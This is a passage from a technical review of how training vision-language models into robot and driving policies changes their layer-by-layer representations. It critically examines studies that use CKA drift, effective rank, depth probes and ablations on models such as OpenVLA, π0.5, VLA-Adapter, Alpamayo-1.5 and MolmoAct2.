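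A larger problem is that Jabbour and colleagues describe the comparison as before and after VLA fine-tuning, but their baseline is Llama 2, not Prismatic. The OpenVLA checkpoints in the study had also been fine-tuned further on LIBERO. The rise from 1.32 to 1.55 therefore combines the effects of VLM training, general robot training and benchmark fine-tuning. Separating out the effect of VLM training would require the same calculation on Prismatic's decoder. The published averages cover the whole language backbone, so they do not show whether the spectrum changed most at layer 0, in the middle or near the output.

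## Changes in image and text representations in OpenVLA and π0.5

Weight maps show where training changed a network's parameters, but not how it changed the representations of images and instructions. To study these representations, Shi and colleagues fed the same inputs to successive checkpoints of OpenVLA and π0.5 and compared the decoder's activations. Training mostly reorganized text representations in π0.5 and image representations in OpenVLA. The study provides much less information about which layers were responsible.

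### Three stages and two sets of inputs

Shi and colleagues label the three stages C0 (the original VLM), C1 (after general robot training) and C2 (after further training on LIBERO). Physical Intelligence mixed captions and question answering into π0.5's training between C0 and C1, so drift over that step is not purely an effect of robot data. Shi and colleagues use a single C2 checkpoint of π0.5 for several LIBERO suites, so any difference between those suites comes from the test inputs.

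The inputs come from LIBERO and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Shi and colleagues put "A photo of" before each COCO caption and "A photo of a robot" before each LIBERO instruction, producing text such as "A photo of a robot pick up ketchup and place it in basket". This gives the text from the two datasets a similar form and keeps the wording of an action request out of the comparison. But the policies do not receive such prompts when they control a robot, and the test would miss any change that appears only when the model has to produce an action.

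The averages are over image tokens, text tokens or both (the joint average), where "image" and "text" refer to positions in the sequence. In both models, text positions can use information from the image, so a change in "text representations" may be a change in how much visual information those positions take in.

### Similarity between modalities and drift between stages

Shi and colleagues use CKA in two ways. Image–text CKA compares the image average with the text average at one layer of one checkpoint. Drift CKA compares one of these averages between two checkpoints at the same layer.

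Image–text CKA and drift CKA can change independently. For example, if each modality has one feature, with values $(-1, 0, 1)$ across three inputs before training, image–text CKA is 1. If training changes both sets of values to $(-1, 1, 0)$, image–text CKA is still 1, but drift CKA is 0.25 for each modality. If training changes only the text values, image–text CKA falls to 0.25, while drift CKA is 1 for images and 0.25 for text. Image–text CKA can therefore stay the same when both representations change, and a drop in it does not show which modality changed.

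Shi and colleagues computed image–text CKA on both datasets but drift CKA only on LIBERO. The drift scores therefore cover simulated tabletop scenes and don't show how much the models' representations of ordinary photographs changed. Drift on photographs would be more useful to anyone worried about losing the VLM's general knowledge.

LIBERO also makes image–text similarity hard to interpret, because each suite has ten tasks and hence only ten different instructions. Suppose that two tasks have two images each. The text feature is $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$, identical within a task, and the image feature is $(-1.2, -0.8, 0.8, 1.2)$ because each task has its own scene. Then

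$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{4^2}{4.16 \times 4} \approx 0.96,$$

even if no attention ever passes between image and text. The score is high simply because both modalities reveal which task is running. COCO is a better test, since its captions vary with the photographs.

A further problem is the lack of a baseline, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They did not use random features, and they did not shuffle the inputs so that each image is paired with the wrong text. Such a baseline matters because CKA between unrelated activations is not zero. For $n$ inputs and two independent sets of $d$ random features with equal variance, it is roughly

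$$\frac{d}{n + d}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, that gives a floor of 0.80 at OpenVLA's width of 4,096 and 0.67 at π0.5's width of 2,048. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, and with 50 directions the floor would be about 0.05. The number of directions can differ between models and between layers, which changes the floor. This change alone could cause some of the rise and fall in an image–text curve.

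### Which modality drifted

Text representations drifted most in π0.5, while image and joint representations drifted most in OpenVLA. Shi and colleagues report the CKA scores in figures but not in the text. They base their claims on relative patterns because CKA values depend on the dataset, pooling and checkpoints.

OpenVLA's image and joint results are probably close to being one result. If $v$ is the average over $|I|$ image tokens and $q$ the average over $|T|$ text tokens, the joint average is

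$$j = \frac{|I|\,v + |T|\,q}{|I| + |T|}.$$

For a 24-token prompt, OpenVLA's 256 image tokens would make up 91% of the joint average. The joint score will therefore follow the image score unless the text vectors vary much more from input to input than the image vectors do. Shi and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA restructured its "visual and cross-modal fusion representations", but the joint score is weak evidence that the cross-modal fusion representations changed.

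The text result for π0.5 has a smaller uncertainty. A marker between the image tokens and the instruction opens the text, and the appendix mentions excluding it from the text average only for PaliGemma. The marker is unusual because, in π0.5, up to 81% of its attention goes to itself, and it receives between 28% and 45% of the attention from other groups of tokens. If the averages for C1 and C2 included the marker, part of the text drift would come from comparing different sets of tokens. The effect could be noticeable because a LIBERO instruction is often only about ten words long.

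Shi and colleagues interpret the drift in π0.5 as text turning into "task-conditioned control features". CKA cannot establish this, because it shows that the arrangement of inputs changed but not what the new arrangement is for. The results in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* are a reason for caution. Grant, Zhao and Wang studied π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and a much smaller policy over more than 25,000 episodes and found that vision dominates language. In one model, prompts could be told apart from the internal representations with 99.3% accuracy, yet changing the prompt did not change the robot's behavior.

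Shi and colleagues also conclude from their own experiments that text has a limited influence and that the policy often performs the original task even when the instruction changes. They swapped the target objects in seven LIBERO instructions, for example asking for a frying pan instead of a moka pot. Success fell to 30% in three cases, but in the other four it dropped by at most ten points or went up. Their attention-blocking tests suggest that π0.5 relies mainly on images to choose its actions, even though its text representations drifted more than its image representations.

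### What the scores reveal about depth

The drift scores are averaged over all decoder layers, so they show which modality changed more but not which layers changed most. If one of π0.5's 18 layers had a CKA of 0.1 and the rest had 1, the average would be 0.95, the same as if every layer had 0.95. The same drop in one of OpenVLA's 32 layers would give an average of 0.97, so averaging also makes a local change look milder in the deeper model.

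Shi and colleagues must have had the layer-by-layer scores, since their protocol compares matching layers before taking the mean, but the appendix describes only the mean. Their project page, put up in May 2026, had no layer scores either and listed the code as coming soon.

Those scores would show whether the change in OpenVLA's image representations comes mostly from its vision encoders and projector or from its decoder. The encoders and projector were not frozen during robot training, and the decoder receives their output. If the image representations already differ strongly at the first decoder layer, most of the change comes from the encoders and projector. If they start out similar and diverge gradually, it comes from the decoder. The average would be low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

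Lee and colleagues found that the geometry of π0.5's embedding table barely changed, so the drift in its text representations more likely arises inside the decoder. Based on the weight maps, layers 1 to 9 are the obvious candidates, but an average over 18 layers cannot confirm that the drift arises there.

Image–text CKA has a value for each layer. It fluctuates across the middle layers in π0.5 and is smoother and often lower in OpenVLA. Of the CKA results, these come closest to showing which layers changed. But each model's curve describes a single checkpoint, and it is evidence about training only where it differs from the original VLM's curve. Even then, as in the toy example, the difference would not show whether the image or the text representations had changed.

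The appendix has one other clue about depth, an analysis of where π0.5's action queries attend. Layers 0 to 3 process the input coarsely, images are used increasingly through layers 8 to 13, and the link between image and action is strongest at layer 14. Layers 15 to 17 mainly pass action information along. This analysis describes how the action expert uses the backbone, and a layer could become important to the expert without its own activations changing much.

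### Attention type as an explanation

Shi and colleagues link the contrast between the models to their attention patterns, which are bidirectional in π0.5 and causal in OpenVLA. But the paper's overview shows that the models differ in many other ways. The overview also includes OpenVLA-OFT, which would have been a useful third case.

| | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting VLM | PaliGemma | Prismatic | Prismatic |
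| Size | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Decoder layers | 18 | 32 | 32 |
| Attention | Bidirectional | Causal | Bidirectional |
| Action output | Flow matching | Action tokens, one at a time | Direct regression |
| CKA results | Yes | Yes | No |

The explanation works best for image–text similarity. In π0.5, information flows both ways between image and text, so the image and text averages can each become more like the other. In OpenVLA, it flows only from image to text, which fits its often lower scores. But PaliGemma and Prismatic already differ in attention in the same way, so a gap with this cause should exist before robot training rather than result from it.

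Attention type poorly explains which modality drifted. In π0.5, text drifted more than images, even though bidirectional attention lets any change in the text spread to the image vectors, which alone should cause more image drift than in a comparable causal model. In OpenVLA, text positions attend to image positions, so the image drift should spread to the text.

Training data is at least as plausible an explanation for the drift in OpenVLA's image representations. OpenVLA trained only on robot demonstrations, while π0.5 also trained on captioning and question answering, which require general visual features. But this doesn't explain the drift in π0.5's text representations, because those tasks also require language ability.

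*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* also reports that features relevant to action are hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA, while a linear readout recovers them accurately from π0.5. The paper relates this to π0.5's hybrid design, which combines a transformer with a separate action generator. This is the second architectural explanation for differences between OpenVLA and π0.5, and comparing only these two models is not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

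OpenVLA-OFT could help test whether attention type explains the difference between OpenVLA and π0.5. It shares OpenVLA's starting VLM and general robot training, but Shi and colleagues list its attention as bidirectional. If its text representations drifted most during fine-tuning, as in π0.5, attention type would be a more likely explanation. The result would not be conclusive, because OpenVLA-OFT also regresses its actions directly and takes the robot's joint state as an extra input. The cleanest experiment would train one VLM twice on the same robot data and change only the attention pattern.

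### Change in "cross-modal layers"

For OpenVLA, these results are closer to evidence against the idea that robot training mainly changes the layers where image and text mix. The largest drift is at the image positions, and causal attention prevents the instruction from reaching those positions at any layer. The drift must therefore come from a change in how the model processes images by themselves, which may have happened in the vision encoders, the projector or the decoder.

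The idea remains possible in π0.5, where text positions can attend to the image from the first decoder layer onward. Their drift could reflect a change in how the model processes words, how it uses the image, or both. Image–text CKA does not distinguish between these explanations because it measures how similar two sets of representations are, and two modalities can have similar representations without exchanging any information. A more direct test would compute text drift at each layer while varying only the instruction, then while varying only the image. If the text positions drifted mainly when the image varied, the change would lie in how π0.5 brings visual information into its text representations, and the layer scores would show where that begins.

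## Drift from layer to layer in VLA-Adapter, OpenVLA-OFT and two driving models

Researchers have published drift scores for individual layers of a few other models, and the layers that drifted most vary by model. In VLA-Adapter, a small robot policy, drift from the original VLM grows with depth and peaks in the last layers. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT also differ from each other most in their last layers, but both are VLAs, so comparing them doesn't show the change from VLM to VLA. In Alpamayo-1.5, which plans paths for cars, the middle layers drifted most.

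### Text representations in VLA-Adapter

VLA-Adapter starts from Prismatic-Qwen2.5-0.5B, a VLM with a 24-layer decoder of width 896. Dalal and colleagues trained it on demonstrations for 10,000 steps, without earlier general robot training. The comparison therefore uses the exact base checkpoint and covers a single round of training. The action head reads features from every decoder layer, so the action loss can reach each layer directly.

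They computed CKA at each layer between the VLM's text-token activations and those of the trained policy. With ordinary imitation training, where the only goal is to predict the demonstrated action, CKA falls with depth and reaches 0.34 at layer 24. The policy also loses 94% of the VLM's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations in photographs.

Dalal and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the output layers. This is plausible because the action loss doesn't penalize those layers for becoming incompatible with the matrix that turns activations into words. But no experiment restored the output layers alone. The decoder computes its answers from layer 24, so damage in any earlier layer would show up there too, and the CKA score at layer 24 includes drift from the 23 layers before it. Still, this result supports the idea that later layers change most more clearly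 than anything measured in OpenVLA or π0.5.

### Matching every layer to a frozen copy

To reduce the drift, Dalal and colleagues run a frozen copy of the VLM on the same images and instructions during training. They penalize the policy wherever its activations depart from the copy's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{24} \sum_{l=1}^{24} \frac{1}{Nd} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(\tilde{h}_{l,i,j} - h_{l,i,j}\right)^2.$$

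Here $h$ comes from the frozen copy and $\tilde{h}$ from the policy, $N$ is the number of image and text tokens, and $d$ is the width. The penalty has a weight of 0.05 in the total loss. Unlike CKA, it is also sensitive to rotations. It covers only image and text positions, so it does not constrain any positions that the policy adds for actions.

With this anchoring, text CKA averages 0.95 across the layers. That average is not directly comparable with 0.34, which describes a single layer. The published curve shows that anchoring preserved the text representations at all depths, but the penalty trains for high similarity, so the effect on the robot is more informative.

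The full method, Anchor-Align, adds a second task. A program converts the motion in each demonstration into one of six words, such as "left" or "up", and the backbone must predict that word from the last token of the instruction. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-PRO and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera angle and sensor noise. The table also shows how accurately a linear probe reads the direction of motion from the backbone.

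| Training | LIBERO-PRO success | LIBERO-Plus success | Direction probe, LIBERO-Spatial | Direction probe, LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 43.1% | 59.9% | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary imitation (VLA-Adapter) | 61.0% | 85.1% | 86.0% | 21.4% |
| Anchoring only | 68.1% | 87.3% | 70.7% | 28.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 71.9% | 90.3% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

Anchoring improved control while keeping the backbone close to the VLM, so the policy did not need most of the drift that ordinary training caused. Some change was necessary, since freezing the backbone gave the worst results on both benchmarks. But on the original LIBERO suites, the frozen version succeeded on 84.5% to 89.6% of tasks, against 89.0% to 99.8% for ordinary training. The 0% success rate that Driess and colleagues measured with a frozen backbone therefore does not hold for every policy and task.

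The largest relative gain came when objects swapped positions. VLA-Adapter succeeded in 2.3% of these tests and Anchor-Align in 22.6%, and averaging over five training runs of each barely changed these figures. Dalal and colleagues also tested a larger policy, built on Qwen2.5-VL, on a physical arm. They trained it to pick up a green mug and then asked for a pink one. After ordinary training, the arm took the green mug in 90% of 20 trials. With Anchor-Align it always took the pink mug, though it placed the mug correctly only 40% of the time.

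Low drift does not guarantee success, however. When the researchers kept the anchoring but scrambled the six direction words, success on LIBERO-PRO was 61.4%, about the same as with ordinary training. Their rebuilt version of knowledge insulation preserved the VLM's text representations about as well as freezing did, but averaged lower than ordinary training on LIBERO-PRO. A VLM can also lose abilities while its CKA stays high. Anchor-Align has a text CKA of 0.91 but keeps only about 65% of the VLM's GQA accuracy.

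### Smaller weight changes as an alternative

If drift is the problem, simply changing the weights less might help. Dalal and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on the same policy:

| Restriction | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Adapter rank 32 instead of 64 | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| One tenth of the learning rate | 55.8% | 71.3% |
| Trained weight change scaled to 90% | 61.8% | 85.0% |
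| Trained weight change scaled to 75% | 59.0% | 82.5% |
| Weight decay on the adapters | 62.4% | 85.6% |
| Anchoring of activations | 68.1% | 87.3% |

None of the general restrictions came close to matching anchoring's success on LIBERO-PRO, and most reduced success on both benchmarks. They likely did worse because they shrink useful and harmful changes alike, while the anchoring penalty targets changes that alter how the VLM represents images and text. The researchers report no CKA for the restricted versions, so it is unclear how much drift each restriction prevented.

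Scaling the weight change to 90% had almost no effect on VLA-Adapter, whereas a similar blend that Aissi and colleagues made from π0-FAST and its VLM failed at most tasks. The two models differ in size, training and action output, with π0-FAST selecting discrete tokens and VLA-Adapter regressing continuous values. The same proportional change in weights can therefore have very different effects on different policies.

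### Action information in VLA-Adapter's late layers

Probes can show what information the late layers gained as they drifted. Dalal and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens at each layer and fitted a linear model to predict the seven numbers of the robot's action from that average. For Anchor-Align, $R^2$ peaks at 0.60 in layer 22, the highest value for any of their training methods. The frozen backbone gained no action information, and the result was similar for the rebuilt knowledge-insulation model.

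Action information is thus easiest to read near the top of the decoder, even in a model whose text representations stayed close to the VLM's. Late layers can take on a new role without losing their old geometry. However, CKA uses only text positions, while the probe averages over all positions, including any where the anchoring penalty does not apply.

The direction probe avoids this mismatch because it reads the last instruction token in the final layer. The researchers fitted it on 8,000 samples from LIBERO-Spatial and tested it on 1,500 new samples from that suite and 1,500 from LIBERO-Object. Ordinary training raised accuracy on Spatial from 43.8% to 86.0%, while accuracy on Object went from 22.8% to 21.4%, a difference of about one standard error. Training therefore made the direction of motion much easier to read in familiar scenes, but in a form that did not carry over to unfamiliar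 ones.

Anchoring alone gave a lower score on Spatial and a higher one on Object, which suggests that some of the drift fit the backbone to the training scenes. Anchor-Align scored highest on both, but its training rewarded the backbone for encoding direction at the same position the probe reads. Even its 30.3% on Object is low, since guessing among six equally common directions would score 17%.

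### From OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT

Grant and colleagues also compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT. They gave both models the same images, 50 from each of four LIBERO suites, averaged each layer's activations and computed the cosine similarity between the two models' averages. The last column converts each similarity into the distance between two vectors of equal length, as a fraction of that length.

| Decoder layers | Cosine similarity | Difference |
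|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 | 15–24% |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 | below 5% |
| 16–28 | 0.997 falling to 0.980 | 8–20% |
| 31 | 0.917–0.938 | 35–41% |

They conclude that fine-tuning "reshapes the final third of the backbone" and leaves the early and middle layers intact. The final third of a 32-layer decoder starts at about layer 21, but the scores show no break there. They begin to decline around layer 16, halfway up. By layer 28 the difference is still only 20%, which is within the range for layer 0. It then roughly doubles by layer 31. It would be more accurate to say that the backbone diverges gradually through the upper half and sharply in the last three layers. The published ranges skip layers 29 and 30, so the sharp change might occur only at layer 31.

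Layer 0 does not fit the conclusion either. Grant and colleagues attribute its lower similarity to a difference in input embeddings. The difference between the models almost disappears by layer 1, so discrepancies in the residual stream do not always grow with depth. The next layer may add a large component that both models share, which would push the cosine of the averages back towards 1 even if the original discrepancy remained.

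The last layers have an obvious reason to differ, since OpenVLA uses the output of layer 31 to select an entry from a vocabulary, whereas OpenVLA-OFT feeds it to an MLP that computes continuous actions. To see whether the training tasks matter as much, Grant and colleagues compared four OpenVLA-OFT models, each fine-tuned on a different LIBERO suite. At layer 31, similarities between these models range from 0.973 to 0.992, which corresponds to differences of 13% to 23%. At layer 16, they range from 0.998 to 0.999, close to the similarity between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. Changing the recipe therefore affected the last layer more than changing the tasks did, but both had similarly small effects at layer 16.

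The researchers attribute the larger change in the final layers to the new action head. Their comparison cannot isolate the head's effect, because OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight steps at once and uses different attention and inputs. The four suite-specific models also diverge most near the final layers, even though they all have the same type of head.

This comparison does not measure how far either policy moved from Prismatic, their common starting VLM. If OpenVLA's original robot training had rewritten layers 1 to 15, both policies would have inherited those changes and could still look nearly identical there. The weight maps cover that earlier step, and they also show a rise in layers 24 to 31, along with a strong change in layer 0. Both results show that the later layers change, but they describe consecutive stages of training, so one does not confirm the other.

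A separate experiment shows why the size of an activation difference is a poor guide to its effect. Grant and colleagues replaced activations with approximations from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features. In OpenVLA, the approximations captured 87% to 96% of the variance, yet success fell to zero when they were inserted at any layer except the last. A small error can make the model choose the wrong action token, which then affects later tokens. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values, could still reach 99.2% success with such approximations.

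### Two driving models and their starting VLMs

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compared two driving models with their VLMs: Alpamayo-1.5 with Cosmos-Reason-2, and OpenREAD with Qwen3-VL-8B. Both driving models inherited their VLM's decoder layer for layer. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) lists an 8.2-billion-parameter backbone developed from Cosmos-Reason2 and a separate 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion-based action expert. *OpenREAD* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer open-ended driving questions and plan a path, with another language model grading its answers.

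The inputs were four kinds of questions about real traffic scenes. Discovery questions ask which objects influence the car, and association questions ask which things go together. Intervention questions ask what would happen after a change, such as the light turning red. Counterfactual questions ask whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red.

Chembu and colleagues report CKA distance, which is 1 minus CKA, so higher values mean more drift. They also measure effective rank, the number of directions that a layer's activations really use. If $p_k$ is the share of variance along direction $k$, then

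$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and a 90/10 split gives about 1.4. Their third measure tracks how much the predicted next word changes from one layer to the next, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change).

In Alpamayo-1.5, CKA distance is about 0.9 across layers 5 to 23, so these layers keep little of the VLM's geometry. In the final ten layers, 27 to 36, the distance averages only 0.12 on discovery questions and 0.11 on intervention questions. By CKA alone, training this model to drive changed the middle of the decoder much more than the end.

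The effective rank of those final layers averages between 1.4 and 3.7 on discovery, association and intervention questions, compared with 43 to 58 in Cosmos-Reason-2. Almost all the variation between inputs has collapsed onto one or a few directions, a loss that CKA barely detects.

A constructed case shows how that can happen. Suppose the VLM's activations have 35% of their variance along one direction and spread the rest evenly over 200 others. Their effective rank is about 60. If training removes the 200 smaller directions and leaves the large one alone, the effective rank drops to 1. CKA between the two versions is

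$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{0.35^2 + 200 \times 0.00325^2}} \approx 0.99.$$

CKA squares the variances, so a single large direction outweighs hundreds of small ones. The same effect may explain why drift appears to shrink towards the end of Alpamayo-1.5. If the late layers of both models share one dominant direction, CKA will be high even if the smaller directions differ greatly. The high CKA scores for anchored VLA-Adapter models could also reflect a shared dominant direction, and no effective ranks are reported to check this.

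On counterfactual questions, the effective rank of Alpamayo-1.5's last ten layers returns to about the VLM's level, and CKA distance rises to 0.41. But the predicted next word still barely changes from layer to layer, with a score of 0.026 compared with 0.48 for Cosmos-Reason-2. Chembu and colleagues think this means the final layers have stopped contributing to the output.

That interpretation applies to text, but a separate action expert produces the path, so layers that no longer affect the next word may still help with driving. Alpamayo-1.5's predicted paths are off by an average of 1.31 meters over three seconds, compared with 1.79 for Cosmos-Reason-2 and 3.97 for OpenREAD. In one test scene, the researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning with instructions to brake or turn, and the path did not change.

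In OpenREAD, by contrast, CKA distance rises smoothly with depth. The table gives averages for its last ten layers and, for both pairs, the change in question-answering accuracy from VLM to driving model.

| Questions | Alpamayo-1.5: accuracy change (points) | OpenREAD: accuracy change (points) | OpenREAD: CKA distance | Effective rank, Qwen3-VL-8B → OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | −42.7 | +16.7 | 0.014 | 37.3 → 47.4 |
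| Association | −47.0 | −16.0 | 0.014 | 14.0 → 27.8 |
| Intervention | −34.6 | −3.9 | 0.036 | 16.4 → 33.2 |
| Counterfactual | −18.3 | −0.4 | 0.265 | 31.5 → 62.3 |

On the first three groups of questions, OpenREAD's final layers have a CKA between 0.96 and 0.99 with the VLM's, which hardly supports Chembu and colleagues' description of them as rebuilt into something different. Their higher effective rank does suggest a change, probably the addition of many directions that each carry little variance. OpenREAD's late layers also revise the predicted word more than the VLM's do, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 against 0.13 to 0.30.

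CKA drift in the late layers does not track the loss of accuracy. In OpenREAD, it is largest on counterfactual questions, where accuracy hardly changed, and very small on association questions, where accuracy fell by 16 points. Alpamayo-1.5 also lost the least accuracy on counterfactual questions, although the CKA distance in its last ten layers is much higher there than on discovery or intervention questions. Effective rank fits Alpamayo-1.5's losses better, since accuracy fell by 35 to 47 points on the three groups of questions where the rank of the final layers collapsed. But this comparison covers only four groups of questions, and the questions themselves affect the rank, as the figures for Qwen3-VL-8B show.

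Some of Alpamayo-1.5's loss may also have little to do with its representations. Its overall accuracy is 36.9%, while random guessing would score 45.8%. A model that had lost the relevant information should still do about as well as guessing. Badly formatted replies could account for part of the gap, because the scoring counts any reply without a recognizable answer as wrong. A bias toward one answer could also contribute.

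OpenREAD shows that training a VLM to drive need not collapse its final layers. Chembu and colleagues suspect that OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5 differed because of their rewards. OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers regardless of the planned path, while Alpamayo-1.5's partly rewarded reasoning that matched the path. The researchers did not retrain either model to test this explanation, and the two models also started from different VLMs. But the starting VLM cannot fully explain lost accuracy. OpenREAD and another driving model, UniDrive-VLA, were both built on Qwen3-VL-8B, yet OpenREAD lost 2.3 points overall and UniDrive-VLA lost 11.2.

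## What can be read from each layer before and after training: depth in Molmo2-ER and MolmoAct2

Probes can show what information a layer gained or lost, which CKA and effective rank cannot. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou, 2026) used probes to compare how well a VLM and the VLA built from it represent depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. Depth was harder to read from the VLA at every decoder layer, and the gap was largest in the last few layers.

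The VLM is Molmo2-ER and the VLA is MolmoAct2-LIBERO, both from the Allen Institute for AI. They share the SigLIP2 vision encoder and a decoder design with 36 layers and a width of 2,560. Hackett and colleagues call the pair "weight-matched" because MolmoAct2 started from Molmo2-ER's weights, though the two models' weights now differ.

Molmo2-ER is unusual among VLMs because its developers trained it specifically on spatial questions, including questions about depth, distance and size. It may therefore have had more depth information to lose than Prismatic or PaliGemma.

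### Three stages of robot training

Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe in *MolmoAct2* how they turned the VLM into a policy. In the first stage, they trained it for 200,000 steps to predict action tokens, updating the vision encoder and projector as well as the decoder. Robot demonstrations made up 90% of the training examples, and the rest were images, videos and text.

The second stage added an action expert and ran for another 100,000 steps. The expert also has 36 layers, and each reads the keys and values of the matching backbone layer. Knowledge insulation kept the expert's flow-matching loss from changing the backbone. In the third stage, the developers fine-tuned the whole model on LIBERO demonstrations alone. They removed the insulation because it brought no consistent benefit at this stage. The best checkpoint came after 40,000 steps.

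Hackett and colleagues describe the backbone as frozen during the second stage, but Fang and colleagues say it kept learning from the token-prediction loss. If so, any of the three stages could have affected the depth information in its layers. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't show which stages did, but running the same probes on the checkpoints in between would show when the damage happened.

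### How the depth probe works

Hackett and colleagues took 400 LIBERO frames from two camera views. They treated the output of Depth Anything 3, a network that estimates depth from a single image, as the correct depth map for each frame, so this network is the teacher. They ran the frames through both models, collected the vectors at the image positions after each layer, and trained a new probe for each layer of each model, 72 in all.

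The probe has 41.8 million parameters and turns a layer's grid of image vectors into a full depth map, so it can combine neighboring patches and pick up information that a linear probe would miss. Every layer's probe has the same size and training, so the scores are comparable across layers.

Consecutive frames of a robot episode look almost identical, so a probe could score well by memorizing the scene if frames from one episode were in both the training and test sets. Hackett and colleagues therefore held out a quarter of the data as complete episodes.

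The score, $d_1$, is the share of pixels for which the predicted depth $\hat{d}$ and the teacher's depth $d$ satisfy

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat{d}}{d},\ \frac{d}{\hat{d}}\right) < 1.25.$$

If the teacher network's depth estimate for a mug is 1 meter, a prediction of 1.2 meters counts as correct and 1.3 does not. Before scoring, the researchers rescale and shift each predicted map to fit the teacher's map as closely as possible, so the score reflects whether the probe recovers the shape of the scene and is a poor measure of absolute distances. The teacher's map is also an estimate, so a prediction can match it and still be wrong.

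### Depth scores by layer

| Decoder layers | Molmo2-ER | MolmoAct2-LIBERO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.705 | 0.617 | 0.089 |
| 9–27 | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.095 |
| 28–35 | 0.744 | 0.578 | 0.166 |
| 35 only | 0.752 | 0.506 | 0.246 |

In the VLM, the score dips from 0.71 at layer 0 to 0.66 at layer 8 and then recovers to about 0.76 near the end. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) found a similar dip and recovery when probing ordinary VLMs for segmentation (identifying which object each part of an image belongs to), so the late recovery is probably normal for a VLM. In MolmoAct2, the score falls at every step from layer 28 to layer 35, by 0.123 in total, while the VLM's score rises by 0.040. This happened even though MolmoAct2 had trained on LIBERO, the source of the test frames.

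The gap is already 0.076 at layer 0, close to the average for layers 0 to 8. Much of the early gap may therefore come from the image vectors that enter the decoder, since robot training also changed the vision encoder and projector. Hackett and colleagues did not probe those vectors before they reached the decoder, so this is a guess.

Second, MolmoAct2's score also drops to 0.534 at layer 10 and 0.523 at layer 11, nearly as low as at the end. Both scores are about 0.17 below the VLM's, as large a gap as at layer 32. By layer 20 the score recovers to 0.644, only 0.040 below the VLM's. Layer 20 can get visual information only through earlier layers, so layer 11 must still have contained the depth information, in a form the probe could not extract. The same check is not possible at layer 35 because no layer comes after it.

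### Removing attention and MLP outputs

To find out what causes the late drop, Hackett and colleagues set either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs of three consecutive decoder layers to zero, ran the frames through the altered model, and trained a new probe on layer 35. They repeated this for 12 three-layer windows covering the whole decoder, for both types of output and both models, for a total of 48 tests.

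| Model and outputs removed | Normal score | Score without layers 33–35 | Change | Largest gain from another window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2, MLP | 0.506 | 0.584 | +0.078 | +0.050 (layers 30–32) |
| MolmoAct2, attention | 0.506 | 0.537 | +0.031 | +0.033 (layers 15–17) |
| Molmo2-ER, MLP | 0.752 | 0.767 | +0.015 | +0.015 (layers 15–17) |
| Molmo2-ER, attention | 0.752 | 0.749 | −0.003 | +0.010 (layers 3–5) |

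Deleting the last three MLP outputs made depth easier to read in MolmoAct2, so these outputs must interfere with it. The gain of 0.078 is 63% of the drop between layers 28 and 35, but about a third of the final gap to the VLM.

The result looks less surprising given that the score at layer 32 is 0.576. Removing the MLP outputs of the next three layers returns the final score to roughly that level, so those MLPs can explain the decline from layer 32 to layer 35 but not the decline before it.

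The test on the VLM is a weaker control than it seems, because the VLM's score hardly changes between layers 32 and 35 and so there was no decline for the deletion to reverse. The test still makes it unlikely that deleting late MLP outputs makes models easier to probe in general.

Hackett and colleagues conclude that robot training repurposes the late MLPs in a way that degrades depth information. The architecture suggests how this could happen. Nothing in MolmoAct2 uses layer 35's output at the image positions, because the token loss applies only where the model predicts text or actions, and the expert reads keys and values, which layer 35 computes from its input. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on whether depth is readable in that output. An MLP has the same weights at every position, so changes that help it predict action tokens also alter what it adds at image positions.

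The drop starts several layers before layer 35, and the score is already down to 0.517 at layer 34. A drop at layer 35 alone would be irrelevant to the robot, but layer 34's output feeds the last set of keys and values.

### Depth in the accumulated MLP outputs

Hackett and colleagues also summed the MLP outputs of all layers up to a given depth and trained probes on that sum, which excludes the decoder's input and the attention outputs. In the VLM, these probes score 0.80 to 0.84 through most of the decoder, while probes on the full stream score 0.66 to 0.75. The scores converge only in the final layers.

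Depth is easier to read from part of the stream than from the whole, and Hackett and colleagues suggest that this is because the input vectors are so large that their variation masks the depth signal. Through the first two thirds of the decoder, the stream is 100 to 1,000 times as large as any single MLP output. Near the end the ratio falls to just over 10, so one MLP can alter the stream much more there. That would help explain why the deletions had the most effect in the late layers.

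MolmoAct2's accumulated MLP outputs closely follow Molmo2-ER's for the first two thirds of the decoder. MolmoAct2's score then falls from about 0.68 to 0.38 over the final layers. A linear probe shows the same drop, from explaining most of the variance in depth to explaining about 3%.

In the early and middle layers, depth is about as readable from the MLP outputs of MolmoAct2 as from those of Molmo2-ER. The MLPs compute these outputs from the residual stream, so MolmoAct2's stream must still contain most of the depth information, and its lower scores in these layers mostly reflect how that information is stored. This argument doesn't apply to the late layers, where depth is no longer readable from MolmoAct2's MLP outputs.

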